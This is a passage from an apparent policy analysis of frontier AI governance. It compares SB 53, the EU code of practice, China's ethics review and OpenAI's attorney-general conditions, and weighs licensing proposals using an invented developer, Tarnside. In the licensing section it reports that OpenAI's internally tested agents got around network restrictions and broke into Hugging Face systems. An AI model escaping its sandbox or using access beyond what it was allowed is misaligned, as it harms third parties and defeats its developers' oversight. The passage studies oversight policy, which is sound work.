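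Commitment 8 also covers resources, which the American state laws leave out. The board must oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. It could not, for example, leave the computing power promised to a group like OpenAI's former Superalignment team to managers alone. A third part of the commitment calls for a healthy risk culture. Kodama and Chen describe several features of such a culture, including open challenge of risk decisions and independent risk staff, as requirements. The code lists them as examples of indicators, so a company that lacked one would not automatically be in breach.

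The code doesn't require the committee's consent before a release. It doesn't protect the committee's members from dismissal and, unlike American bank rules, it doesn't require the chief risk officer to report to the board. The code goes well beyond SB 53 in the internal checks it requires, but it doesn't change who makes the final decision on a release.

### What it means to sign the code

Companies that sign the voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties apply whether or not they sign. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

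Meta refused to sign the code. According to Kodama and Chen, it must therefore show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements. Official guidelines suggest it could compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. They also warn that it may face more requests for information and access to its models. Meta may therefore have to explain who oversees systemic risk, even though it never agreed to Commitment 8. It could reasonably argue that the Act doesn't require a board committee, since the binding articles never mention one.

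xAI is the more awkward example because it accepted the governance commitment and Musk controls its parent. A committee of SpaceX directors could satisfy the code's description of oversight even if Musk's votes put some of them on the board. The code does offer "another suitable independent body" as an alternative, but doesn't say how independent of a controlling founder it has to be.

### China's ethics committees

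China requires organisations that work in the life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics review committee if their research touches on sensitive ethical areas. The requirement comes from trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, which ten government bodies issued in 2023 and which took effect that December. The measures apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals. The committee needs at least seven members, including people with legal and ethical expertise and some from outside the organisation. It reviews projects before they start and can approve them, send them back for changes or reject them.

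Some projects then need a second review by outside experts. The government's list of these projects includes AI systems that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. Organisations register their committees with the government and report on their work every year. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft measures that adapted this review system to AI.

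On paper, this combines a structure requirement with a process requirement, which none of the American state laws does. But the organisation appoints the committee, so a founder who runs the company may also choose most of the people who review its projects. The review also developed from research ethics, where the usual worry is harm to the subjects of an experiment or misuse of its results, so a committee could check a training project for privacy and fairness and approve it without asking whether the finished model might escape its developer's control. And because the rule applies only to research in "sensitive" areas, a company has some room to decide that an ordinary training run falls outside them.

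### Conditions that bind only OpenAI

The strongest governance duties on any American developer come from OpenAI's agreement with two state attorneys general rather than from a statute. In October 2025 OpenAI converted its business arm into a public benefit corporation. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, not to object, because both states supervise charities, including OpenAI's non-profit parent. The attorneys general used this power to negotiate conditions.

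Two of the conditions substantially strengthen the power of the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the two. The committee's chair, who does not sit on the company's board, can also observe the board's meetings and receive its information, so the committee does not have to rely on the chief executive to learn what is going on.

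The conditions also gave the non-profit a year to have at least two directors, including that chair, who do not serve on the company's board. If the rest serve on both boards, most of the people overseeing the company will also sit on the board they oversee. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, whereas SB 53 allows a company to explain such changes afterwards.

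The attorneys general, as charity regulators, had unusual leverage over one company at one moment. They could not have demanded these conditions of Meta or xAI, which no charity controls and which were not asking them for anything. The conditions are good evidence that a frontier developer can operate, raise money and stay near the front of the field while a committee holds a legal power to stop its releases, but they are no evidence that a legislature could enact such a power over the opposition of companies with a controlling founder.

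### What must exist and what a company need only describe

The table sets these rules side by side, leaving out duties that have nothing to do with governance.

| Law or agreement | What must exist | What the company need only describe | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | An anonymous reporting channel, with quarterly reports to officers and directors | Governance practices, and how it reviews risk before a release | The attorney general, without routine audits | Up to $1 million per violation; employees can sue over the channel |
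| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An ownership statement filed with the state | The same topics, "in detail" | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing ownership statement |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | A yearly independent audit, a reporting channel and an ownership statement | The same topics as in California | An auditor the company hires, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
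| EU code, enforceable since August 2026 | Named responsibilities for systemic risk, and resources to match | A summary of its framework, where this helps to manage risk | The EU's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China's ethics review measures, since December 2023 | A committee that approves sensitive research in advance | Very little | Government departments, through registration and yearly reports | Mostly set by other laws |
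| Conditions on OpenAI, since October 2025 | A safety committee that can halt a release, and some separate directors | Nothing | Two attorneys general | Court action |

If Tarnside had no governance checks, the American state laws would require it to create a reporting channel and hire an auditor. The EU code would require it to decide who is responsible for what. Neither would give anyone inside Tarnside the right to delay a model that the chief executive wanted to release.

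### The company chooses what to promise

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It explains how the company evaluates and limits the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI sabotage and loss of control. It also covers model weight security and incident response. OpenAI's equivalent is its Frontier Governance Framework. A developer that writes a separate document for the law can keep its more ambitious promises in another document.

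Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to both approve certain risk reports. SB 53 makes such a promise enforceable only if it is also part of the company's legal framework. The law could still apply if Anthropic falsely claimed to be following the voluntary policy, because that claim might be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

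Because developers can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, the law gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose Tarnside's lawyers are choosing between two sentences for its framework. One says that senior leaders consider safety before each release. The other says that the head of safety sends the board committee a written opinion at least five working days before a release, and that the release waits for the committee's vote. The second describes a real check, but Tarnside would break the law if it released a model four working days after the opinion was sent. It could hardly break the first. If Tarnside wants to avoid penalties, it should choose the first sentence, even if in practice it does what the second describes. New York's requirement for detail counters this incentive, as would a regulator that sent vague frameworks back.

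A dispute in February 2026 shows how compliance can depend on a company's own wording. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour in some models with that rating. OpenAI said it had complied. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When a company is accused of breaking a rule it wrote, its account of what it meant is hard to disprove.

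### Enforcement so far

As of November 2026, no fine against a frontier developer under SB 53 or the EU rules seems to have become public. Companies may be complying, or the authorities may have barely started enforcing the rules.

In Europe, the AI Office gained its formal powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents and access to models, require corrective measures, impose fines and, in serious cases, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Models already on sale before August 2025 have an extra year, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The European Commission says the office will still prefer "technical compliance dialogues", the private conversations it has held with developers since 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU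 AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's actions in its first months will decide whether companies take the code of practice seriously.

Private dialogue may suit governance better than fines, because an official can ask who really made a decision and follow up on the answer. Bank supervisors work in much the same way. But the public can't tell whether the dialogue is productive or just polite, and supervisors repeatedly warned Silicon Valley Bank about its weak governance before it failed.

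The penalties differ greatly in size. For a developer with yearly revenue of 10 billion, in euros or dollars, the European maximum is €300 million. California's $1 million is less than an hour's revenue, and will seldom outweigh what a developer gains from even a day's head start. California's law relies mainly on publicity, though penalties for several violations can add up and a lawsuit by the state is embarrassing in itself.

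In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

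*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study (Singer, Bateman and colleagues 2026), is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims. It sees the law as a critical first step that will produce evidence for later policy. It concludes that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Some of the study's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives developers' incident reports.

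The advocacy group's criticism describes SB 53's governance provisions more accurately than the word "verify" does. The state receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. The law gives it no routine right to read a safety committee's minutes or interview the head of safety, so it would usually learn that a committee had stopped meeting only if an employee reported it. As Singer and colleagues point out, California could improve matters without new legislation by expecting more detail in developers' frameworks. If the state accepts a framework that says only that senior leaders consider safety, it will have nothing to verify. Illinois's auditors could supply some of the missing evidence, but not before 2028.

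## Proposals to make permission to build AI depend on governance

In the United States and Europe, a frontier developer does not need permission to train or sell a model. A developer with weak governance can continue if it has honestly described the weakness. A licensing law would make it illegal to build or release frontier models without a government agency's permission. The agency could attach conditions and withdraw permission from a company that broke them. Politicians, researchers and developers have proposed forms of licensing since 2023, but few of these proposals would make permission depend on who makes decisions inside the company.

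### The model, the training run or the company

A government could license models, training runs or companies. With a model licence, an agency examines each finished model before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration examines a new drug. With a training licence, the developer needs permission before starting a large training run. The agency has no model to test yet, so it has to judge the plan, the security of the data centre and the results from earlier models. A company licence works like a bank's charter. The agency examines the company's owners, directors, staff and procedures, and the company may then train and release models as long as it keeps to the licence's conditions.

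The choice of what to license matters because AI can cause harm before it is released. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing internally got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues say OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A model licence would not have covered these agents, because OpenAI had not released them. A training licence might have, if it had included conditions on testing. Under a company licence, the regulator could also have asked who at OpenAI was supposed to hear about the traffic in May, and what that person could have stopped.

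Only a company licence is mainly about governance, but legislators can attach governance conditions to other kinds of licence too. For example, an agency could refuse to consider a model unless the developer's head of safety had signed the application.

### Early proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including employees of several leading developers, distinguished a licence to develop a model from a licence to deploy it. They thought licensing would be justified only where an activity could cause large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. The safety standards they suggested were mostly product requirements, such as assessing a model's risks before release and letting outsiders examine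 it.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley came closer to a company licence in a short framework that September. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models if they maintained programmes for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting. It could also audit applicants. An auditor examining a risk management programme will ask who runs it and whether the company listens to them, so the regulator could have used audits to examine governance. But the two senators' 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, focused on models instead, and would have required developers to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release.

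### The case for regulating the company

California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to attach rules to models. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses this example to argue for entity-based regulation, meaning rules that attach to a company as a whole rather than to a particular model or use.

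They argue partly that a company's yearly spending on AI research is easier to establish than the computing power used to train a model. A law based on computing power would have to say whether to count power lost when a training run fails and restarts, and power used to generate artificial training data. It would also have to say whether it covers a smaller model built on a more efficient design that a model above the threshold helped to discover. Legislators could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their training around the answers.

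Their other argument, which is more relevant to governance, is that an inspector who looks only at finished models will miss important dangers. These include dangers that don't belong to any particular model, such as the theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging the systems that keep models under control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies, partly because financial products change too fast for rules on each one.

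This is only limited support for a company licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the rules should require, so a law could follow their advice about which companies to cover and then ask those companies only to publish test results. A regulator could also approve of a company while knowing very little about its latest model. A developer with a strong safety committee can still release something dangerous by mistake, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties should concern models. Regulating the company seems best suited to checking whether anyone will act on a bad test result, which a test can't show.

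### What the 2026 proposals would require inside the company

*Advanced AI Framework*, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), asks governments to impose three requirements that bear on a company's own decisions. A developer's safety framework would have to name the corporate officer primarily accountable for carrying it out. The developer would have to certify to a government agency every year that it had complied with its safety framework, with penalties for material misrepresentation. It would also have to give employees and contractors an anonymous channel for reporting breaches or serious dangers, whereas California requires a channel only for safety employees.

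Each of these is weaker than an existing precedent. Tarnside, the invented developer, could name its chief executive as the accountable officer, and that officer would not need the power to stop anything. The company would issue the yearly certificate, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to sign personally. Tarnside would not have to pass reports from the channel to its directors, although California already requires this.

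Anthropic also sets out options for how an agency might block dangerous models. The agency could ban further releases if the required reports or evaluations were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. None of these conditions concerns internal governance, so if Tarnside's chief executive overruled the accountable officer and released a model that an evaluator had judged acceptable, the agency would have no grounds to act, even if the officer turned out to be right.

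OpenAI had published its own blueprint eight days earlier. It would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine how they carry out their safety frameworks, their internal controls and their governance structures, much as Illinois will from 2028. The auditor would test each developer against a framework the developer wrote. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would also have to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

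The blueprint would also replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could displace them before the federal evaluation methods and auditors exist. California's quarterly reports to directors could then be lost, with no federal replacement for several years.

Amodei's five principles for legislation, published in November, would give the government much more power over models. In Parekh's summary, developers would assess every frontier model from the start of training or internal use, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine it. The government could block a training run as well as a release, and could hold back a model if its safeguards were no longer adequate for its capabilities. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. The fourth principle is a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

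Of the five, only embedded evaluators would be a governance requirement. The principles would not require any company to adopt the separation of power that Amodei called for in June. An evaluator might find that a chief executive had ignored the safety staff, but the grounds for blocking a training run would still be the model's capabilities and safeguards. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Parekh, they proposed no government role or enforcement.

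Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The effect on AI companies' governance would depend on which parts of FINRA the new body copied. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must belong to FINRA, which approves new members and large changes of ownership. Each firm must appoint a chief compliance officer, and its chief executive must certify every year that it has a process for testing its compliance policies. A body that copied these rules would license companies subject to governance conditions, but one that copied only FINRA's private funding and industry expertise, and used them to write tests for models, would not.

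Other proposals would ban certain kinds of AI outright. Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit AI far beyond human ability and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. Internal approval matters less when nobody may build a system, but employees will probably be the first to notice that a project violates the ban. Even a ban would therefore work better if employees could report violations to someone with the power to stop the project.

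On 7 December two California state senators announced bills to slow self-improving AI. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and how much to advancing their models, and independent evaluators would check the figures. It would also cap the share of computing power used for self-improvement and make companies wait before using a new model to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Attorney General Rob Bonta, a sponsor of the bill, sued OpenAI in November over the agents that escaped its control, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its tests adequately.

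The provision of Becker's bill that comes closest to governance would let the emergency services office make developers dedicate a percentage of their computing power to reducing risk, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). Under such a rule, keeping a promise like the one OpenAI made to its Superalignment team would no longer depend on management alone. The rule would give safety staff more computing power but no say over whether a model is released.

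The other senator, Jerry McNerney, proposed a temporary pause on self-improvement research and, in a separate measure, continuous oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. The package also aims to ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A shutdown plan could become a governance check if the law required each company to name who can order a shutdown, and if that person did not report to the executive who wants the system running.

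| Proposal | What it would require inside the company | What outsiders could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | A named officer, a yearly certificate and a reporting channel | Releases, on four listed grounds, if legislators choose this option |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A yearly audit that includes governance structures | Nothing before release |
| Amodei's five principles | Embedded evaluators | Training runs and releases |
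| Becker's bill | Verified monthly reports, and possibly a minimum share of computing power for safety | Some research and internal use |
| McNerney's bills | Continuous oversight by outside evaluators | Self-improvement research, during the pause |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | A named owner and a recorded challenge for each major decision | Listed training runs, releases and uses of agents |

Most of these proposals would let more people see or question what a developer's leaders decide. Those that include a power to stop something mostly give it to a government agency and make it depend on the model's abilities or the company's spending on research. Only the last proposal would both change how a company makes these decisions and give an outsider a general power to halt them.

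### A named owner and an outside stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues would introduce their measures in three stages. Companies would first publish who holds which powers. They would then sign a contract that lets an outsider stop certain actions, and legislation would follow.

Suppose Tarnside wants to release a model and the head of safety objects. Before the release, the company would have to record who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, and whether anyone could still reverse it. The challenger's pay and promotion could not depend on the release. If the chief executive overrode the objection, the public summary would name the chief executive but not the challenger, so that junior staff could object without suffering for it. If something later went badly wrong, a public review would examine whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence at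 the time and whether the warning got a written answer. British regulators ask for something close to this from a bank's senior managers, but under this proposal the record must exist before the decision takes effect.

A supervisory team inside Tarnside would read the full record. All participating developers would pay for these teams through a common fund, so that none could cut off its own supervisors' salaries. If the team disagreed with the release, it would take its objection first to a named executive, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. This process ends with a power to stop three kinds of action: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment. Because the process takes time, the team would also need the power to order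 an emergency stop, which would last only briefly unless the independent body extended it.

The person with the power to order a stop would not report to the chief executive, and Tarnside could not dismiss them. A controlling founder therefore could not use their votes to remove this person, which is a large advantage over a board committee. But the founder could still refuse to sign the contract, or leave it when a stop became expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and expect that a company facing a stop to years of work might withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. They conclude that lasting oversight will need licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

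Another weakness of the proposal is that outside supervisors with strong powers do not always use them. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years, but the bank still collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this case and suggest recording and reviewing the supervisor's decisions not to act. They also want each company to say whether anyone has ever used or tested its stop. This is a good idea because a rehearsal might reveal that nobody on duty at night knows how to halt a training run. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some interest in a rule that makes companies keep decision records.

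### Internal audit

A supervisor depends on the company for information, so someone inside the company has to check that it is right. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, adapts a model from banking to do this. It divides the work between the teams that create the risks, specialists who challenge those teams, and internal auditors who check both and report to the board. The EU's code of practice divides the work in much the same way.

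Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that internal auditors would look for safety practices that exist on paper but don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Internal auditors are there all year, unlike the annual outside auditor Illinois requires, so they can investigate a rumour about a skipped test while the model is still in training. Schuett also lists drawbacks. Audits slow a company down, senior managers can bring the auditors under their influence, and the auditors must be able to recognise a bad safety practice, which is difficult in such a new field.

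Banks are a discouraging precedent. Many British banks had three lines of defence before the 2008 crisis. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the system promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security", because responsibilities were blurred and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. The risk manager at Wells Fargo who answered to the head of the branches had the same problem. A licence could not give auditors the status that the Commission found missing, but it could solve part of the problem by requiring a developer to get the regulator's consent before dismissing its head of internal audit, and to send every audit report to the regulator as well as the board.

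### A sample licence condition

None of the proposals above says what should happen if a company has a strong safety committee and then replaces it. A licence condition could deal with this as follows:

1. The company must have a safety committee of at least three directors who have no other job at the company and no family or business ties to anyone who controls it.
2. The company may not start a large training run, put a new frontier model to use internally, or release one, without the committee's recorded consent.
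3. The company must give the regulator 30 days' notice before it appoints or removes a member, changes the committee's powers, or cuts its staff or budget by more than 10% in a year. The regulator may forbid a change that would make the committee less independent or less capable, and must give its reasons.
4. If a member leaves without that notice, the committee cannot consent to anything until the regulator has accepted a replacement. Models already in use may stay in use.
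5. The company may appeal to a court, which must decide within 30 days.

Suppose Tarnside's committee refuses on Monday to release a model. That night the founder, who has 64% of the votes, signs a document removing all three members and electing three acquaintances with no formal ties to him. On Tuesday morning the new committee approves the release.

Under California's SB 53, Tarnside would probably only have to publish a revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. Under the sample condition, the three directors lose their seats, because the licence does not change the company law that lets shareholders dismiss them. But the new committee's consent has no effect until the regulator accepts its members, so Tarnside can't lawfully release the model on Tuesday. The condition would work at SpaceX as well as at Meta, because it limits what the company may do without changing the founder's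 votes.

A patient founder would do better by waiting until the day after a release, when the next big decision was three months away, and then giving proper notice that he wanted three new members. The 30 days would end well before that decision, so the outcome would depend on whether the regulator objected. It could easily reject a former employee of the founder's other companies, but it would have much more trouble rejecting a respected engineer with no ties to him who sincerely believes that Tarnside is too cautious. The condition protects the committee's independence, but it can't ensure that the members will be careful.

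The founder might not need to replace any directors, because those who know he will decide on their re-election may consent to a release they dislike. A single fixed term of, say, four years would reduce this pressure, though he could still offer a loyal director a well-paid job afterwards unless the licence forbade it. He might also call a release a "preview" and offer it to 10,000 customers, so the licence would have to define release by how many outsiders can use the model.

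The condition could also harm a company that had done nothing wrong. If a member died, clause 4 would stop all new training runs and releases until the regulator acted. An exception could let the other members continue for 60 days after a death or serious illness. Resignations are harder to exempt, because a founder can force a member to resign. The regulator could speak to the departing member privately before deciding whether the exception applied.

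If Tarnside released the model anyway, the regulator would need a penalty that it was willing to use. The Davis-Besse case suggests that it might be unwilling to revoke the licence. A threat to refuse permission for the next large training run is more believable, and a refusal would delay the founder, who was trying to gain time.

### The case against licensing

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued early against licensing in a Brookings Institution article, *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2023). He feared that licences would strengthen already dominant companies, an objection that also applies to other costly rules. His title suggests that legislators could instead impose the duties in a licence directly, without requiring developers to get permission first.

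For many governance requirements, an ordinary law is a good alternative to requiring permission. It can order every frontier developer to have an internal auditor or a reporting channel, and a court can punish those that don't. Permission in advance is more useful where a later penalty can't undo the damage, as when a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model. The regulator also doesn't have to prove in court that a new committee is weaker than the old one while customers are already using the model.

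Another objection is delay. Khan notes that even OpenAI's milder plan would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up with every release. Under a licence, a staff shortage would instead make companies wait. The reply is that a company licence, unlike a model licence, needs no new examination for each release. The sample condition could also treat the regulator's silence after 30 days as consent. This would protect the company from a slow regulator, but it would limit the check to what the regulator's staff could review in that time.

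Khan points out that nobody has settled how to measure some of the gravest risks, including loss of control and self-improvement, which is a serious difficulty for any licence that depends on test results. Governance conditions are easier to enforce without such measurements, but the experience of banks with compulsory committees gives little reason to expect these conditions to replace the missing tests.

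Licensing also gives officials power they could abuse, for example by delaying a licence to punish a critic or obtain a favour. To limit this danger, Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to seek remedies in court, act only on listed violations and treat models of similar capability alike. Parekh reports that Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. These safeguards are easier to apply to a test score than to a judgement that a founder or director is unfit. A narrow power, such as the regulator's right to object to a committee member for stated reasons, is therefore safer than a general power to decide who is fit to run an AI company.

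Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for entity-based regulation, proposes voluntary private certification rather than a state licence in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise private organisations to certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Private certifiers could hire experts more easily than an agency and revise their standards faster, and no official would decide who may build AI.

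Ball's plan has two weaknesses as a way to protect governance checks. A founder who did not want a certifier asking about his safety committee could opt out and accept the risk of lawsuits. Certifiers would also compete for customers, and the most lenient might attract the most unless the government supervised them closely. Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that compliance with AI law should not protect companies from liability at all. Without that protection, Ball's plan would need another incentive for developers to join.

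Legislators could also choose a compromise between a licence and an ordinary legal duty. A developer would not have to apply for permission to train and release models, but it could not start a large training run or release a model unless the regulator had accepted the members of its safety committee. A company with a stable committee would rarely need the regulator's consent, but Tarnside's founder would need it as soon as he dismissed his committee.

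## Which developers a mandate would reach

A law can protect Tarnside's safety committee from competition only if it also applies to Tarnside's rivals. The fourth premise of the argument for a mandate is that a law can reach every rival that matters. Whether a law does so depends largely on its coverage threshold, the level of computing power, revenue or spending above which it applies.

### Where the thresholds lie

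The three American state laws use the same two thresholds. A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations is a frontier developer. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has the heavier duties. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. New York also counts affiliates but exempts universities doing academic research, according to Morrison Foerster.

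The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. Anthropic proposed the same compute figure in June 2026, with research spending as an alternative to revenue. Its earlier post, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested a revenue cutoff of only about $100 million. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would cover only companies that meet both a revenue test and a spending test.

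| Law or proposal | Computing operations | Money test for the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in revenue last year |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, or a smaller model that the AI Office designates | None |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, *or* more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
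| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ | More than $50 million in revenue *and* at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years |

Outsiders can't be sure which companies these figures cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, relied on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concluded that California's SB 53 would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI, but Anthropic had already published a framework to comply with the law. Developers seldom reveal their training compute, so a regulator depends heavily on companies to identify themselves. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and to favor ones that outsiders can verify.

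### Four companies

Suppose that Tarnside, the large laboratory, has three invented rivals, and that everyone's yearly figures have been steady for three years.

- **Tarnside** has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It earns $8 billion a year and spends $6 billion on AI research.
- **Fellgate**, a startup, has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It has released nothing, earns nothing and spends $3 billion a year of its investors' money.
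- **Brackwater**, a shipping and supermarket group, has revenue of $40 billion. Its AI division has trained a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and sells it in America and Europe. The division earns $100 million and spends $800 million.
- **Lumenka**, based outside the United States and the EU, publishes its model weights for anyone to download. Its best model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations. It earns $300 million and spends $700 million.

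| Company | California and New York | EU | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnside | Full duties | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fellgate | Lighter duties | Not until it releases a model there | Covered | Not as a large developer |
| Brackwater | Full duties | Covered | Escapes | Covered |
| Lumenka | Escapes | Covered | Escapes | Escapes |

Fellgate would escape any mandate that makes revenue a condition of coverage. In California it would still have to publish a basic report when it released a model, report serious incidents, and refrain from punishing safety staff who raise concerns. But it wouldn't need a safety framework, so it wouldn't have to describe its governance, and it wouldn't need a reporting channel to its directors. The law's civil penalty also applies only to large developers. One real company like this is Safe Superintelligence, which the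 OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in 2024. It raised about $3 billion within a year without selling a product.

Even if Fellgate succeeded, the full law would not apply to it at once. If it launched a product in January and earned $4 billion in revenue by December, California would still treat it as small until the new year, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. The FRONTIER Act recalculates every month, which is better, but a company that spent $9 billion over three years and had no revenue would still fall outside its main duties. Anthropic's proposal avoids this problem by joining its revenue and spending tests with "or". California's law would, oddly, also cover Fellgate before it had revenue if its founder controlled a large retailer, because the retailer's revenue would count.

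Brackwater falls outside Anthropic's test because the test counts only AI revenue, and Brackwater's research spending is just below $1 billion. A conglomerate would also have some freedom to decide which revenue comes from AI. If Brackwater's supermarkets use its model to set prices, for example, it is unclear whether the extra profits are AI revenue. California avoids this problem by counting everything the group earns. The FRONTIER Act is also meant to count affiliates, but it defines them as companies linked "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a parent that owns its laboratory directly, which is surely a drafting mistake.

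Lumenka's model is too small to be covered by the state laws or the FRONTIER Act. It is large enough for Anthropic's framework, but Lumenka's revenue and research spending are both below that framework's thresholds. The state laws also do not cover the companies that distribute the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, a business that only hosts, licenses or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. A New York company could therefore sell Lumenka's model to thousands of customers without anyone in the chain having a governance duty.

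### Which board has to hold the check

A mandate could cover Brackwater and still leave open who inside the group must answer for its models. If Brackwater put its AI work in a subsidiary whose three directors were all Brackwater executives, California's quarterly safety reports would go to the subsidiary's officers and directors, because the developer is the company that trained the model. Brackwater's own board would not have to receive the reports, even though it sets the subsidiary's budget and could close it.

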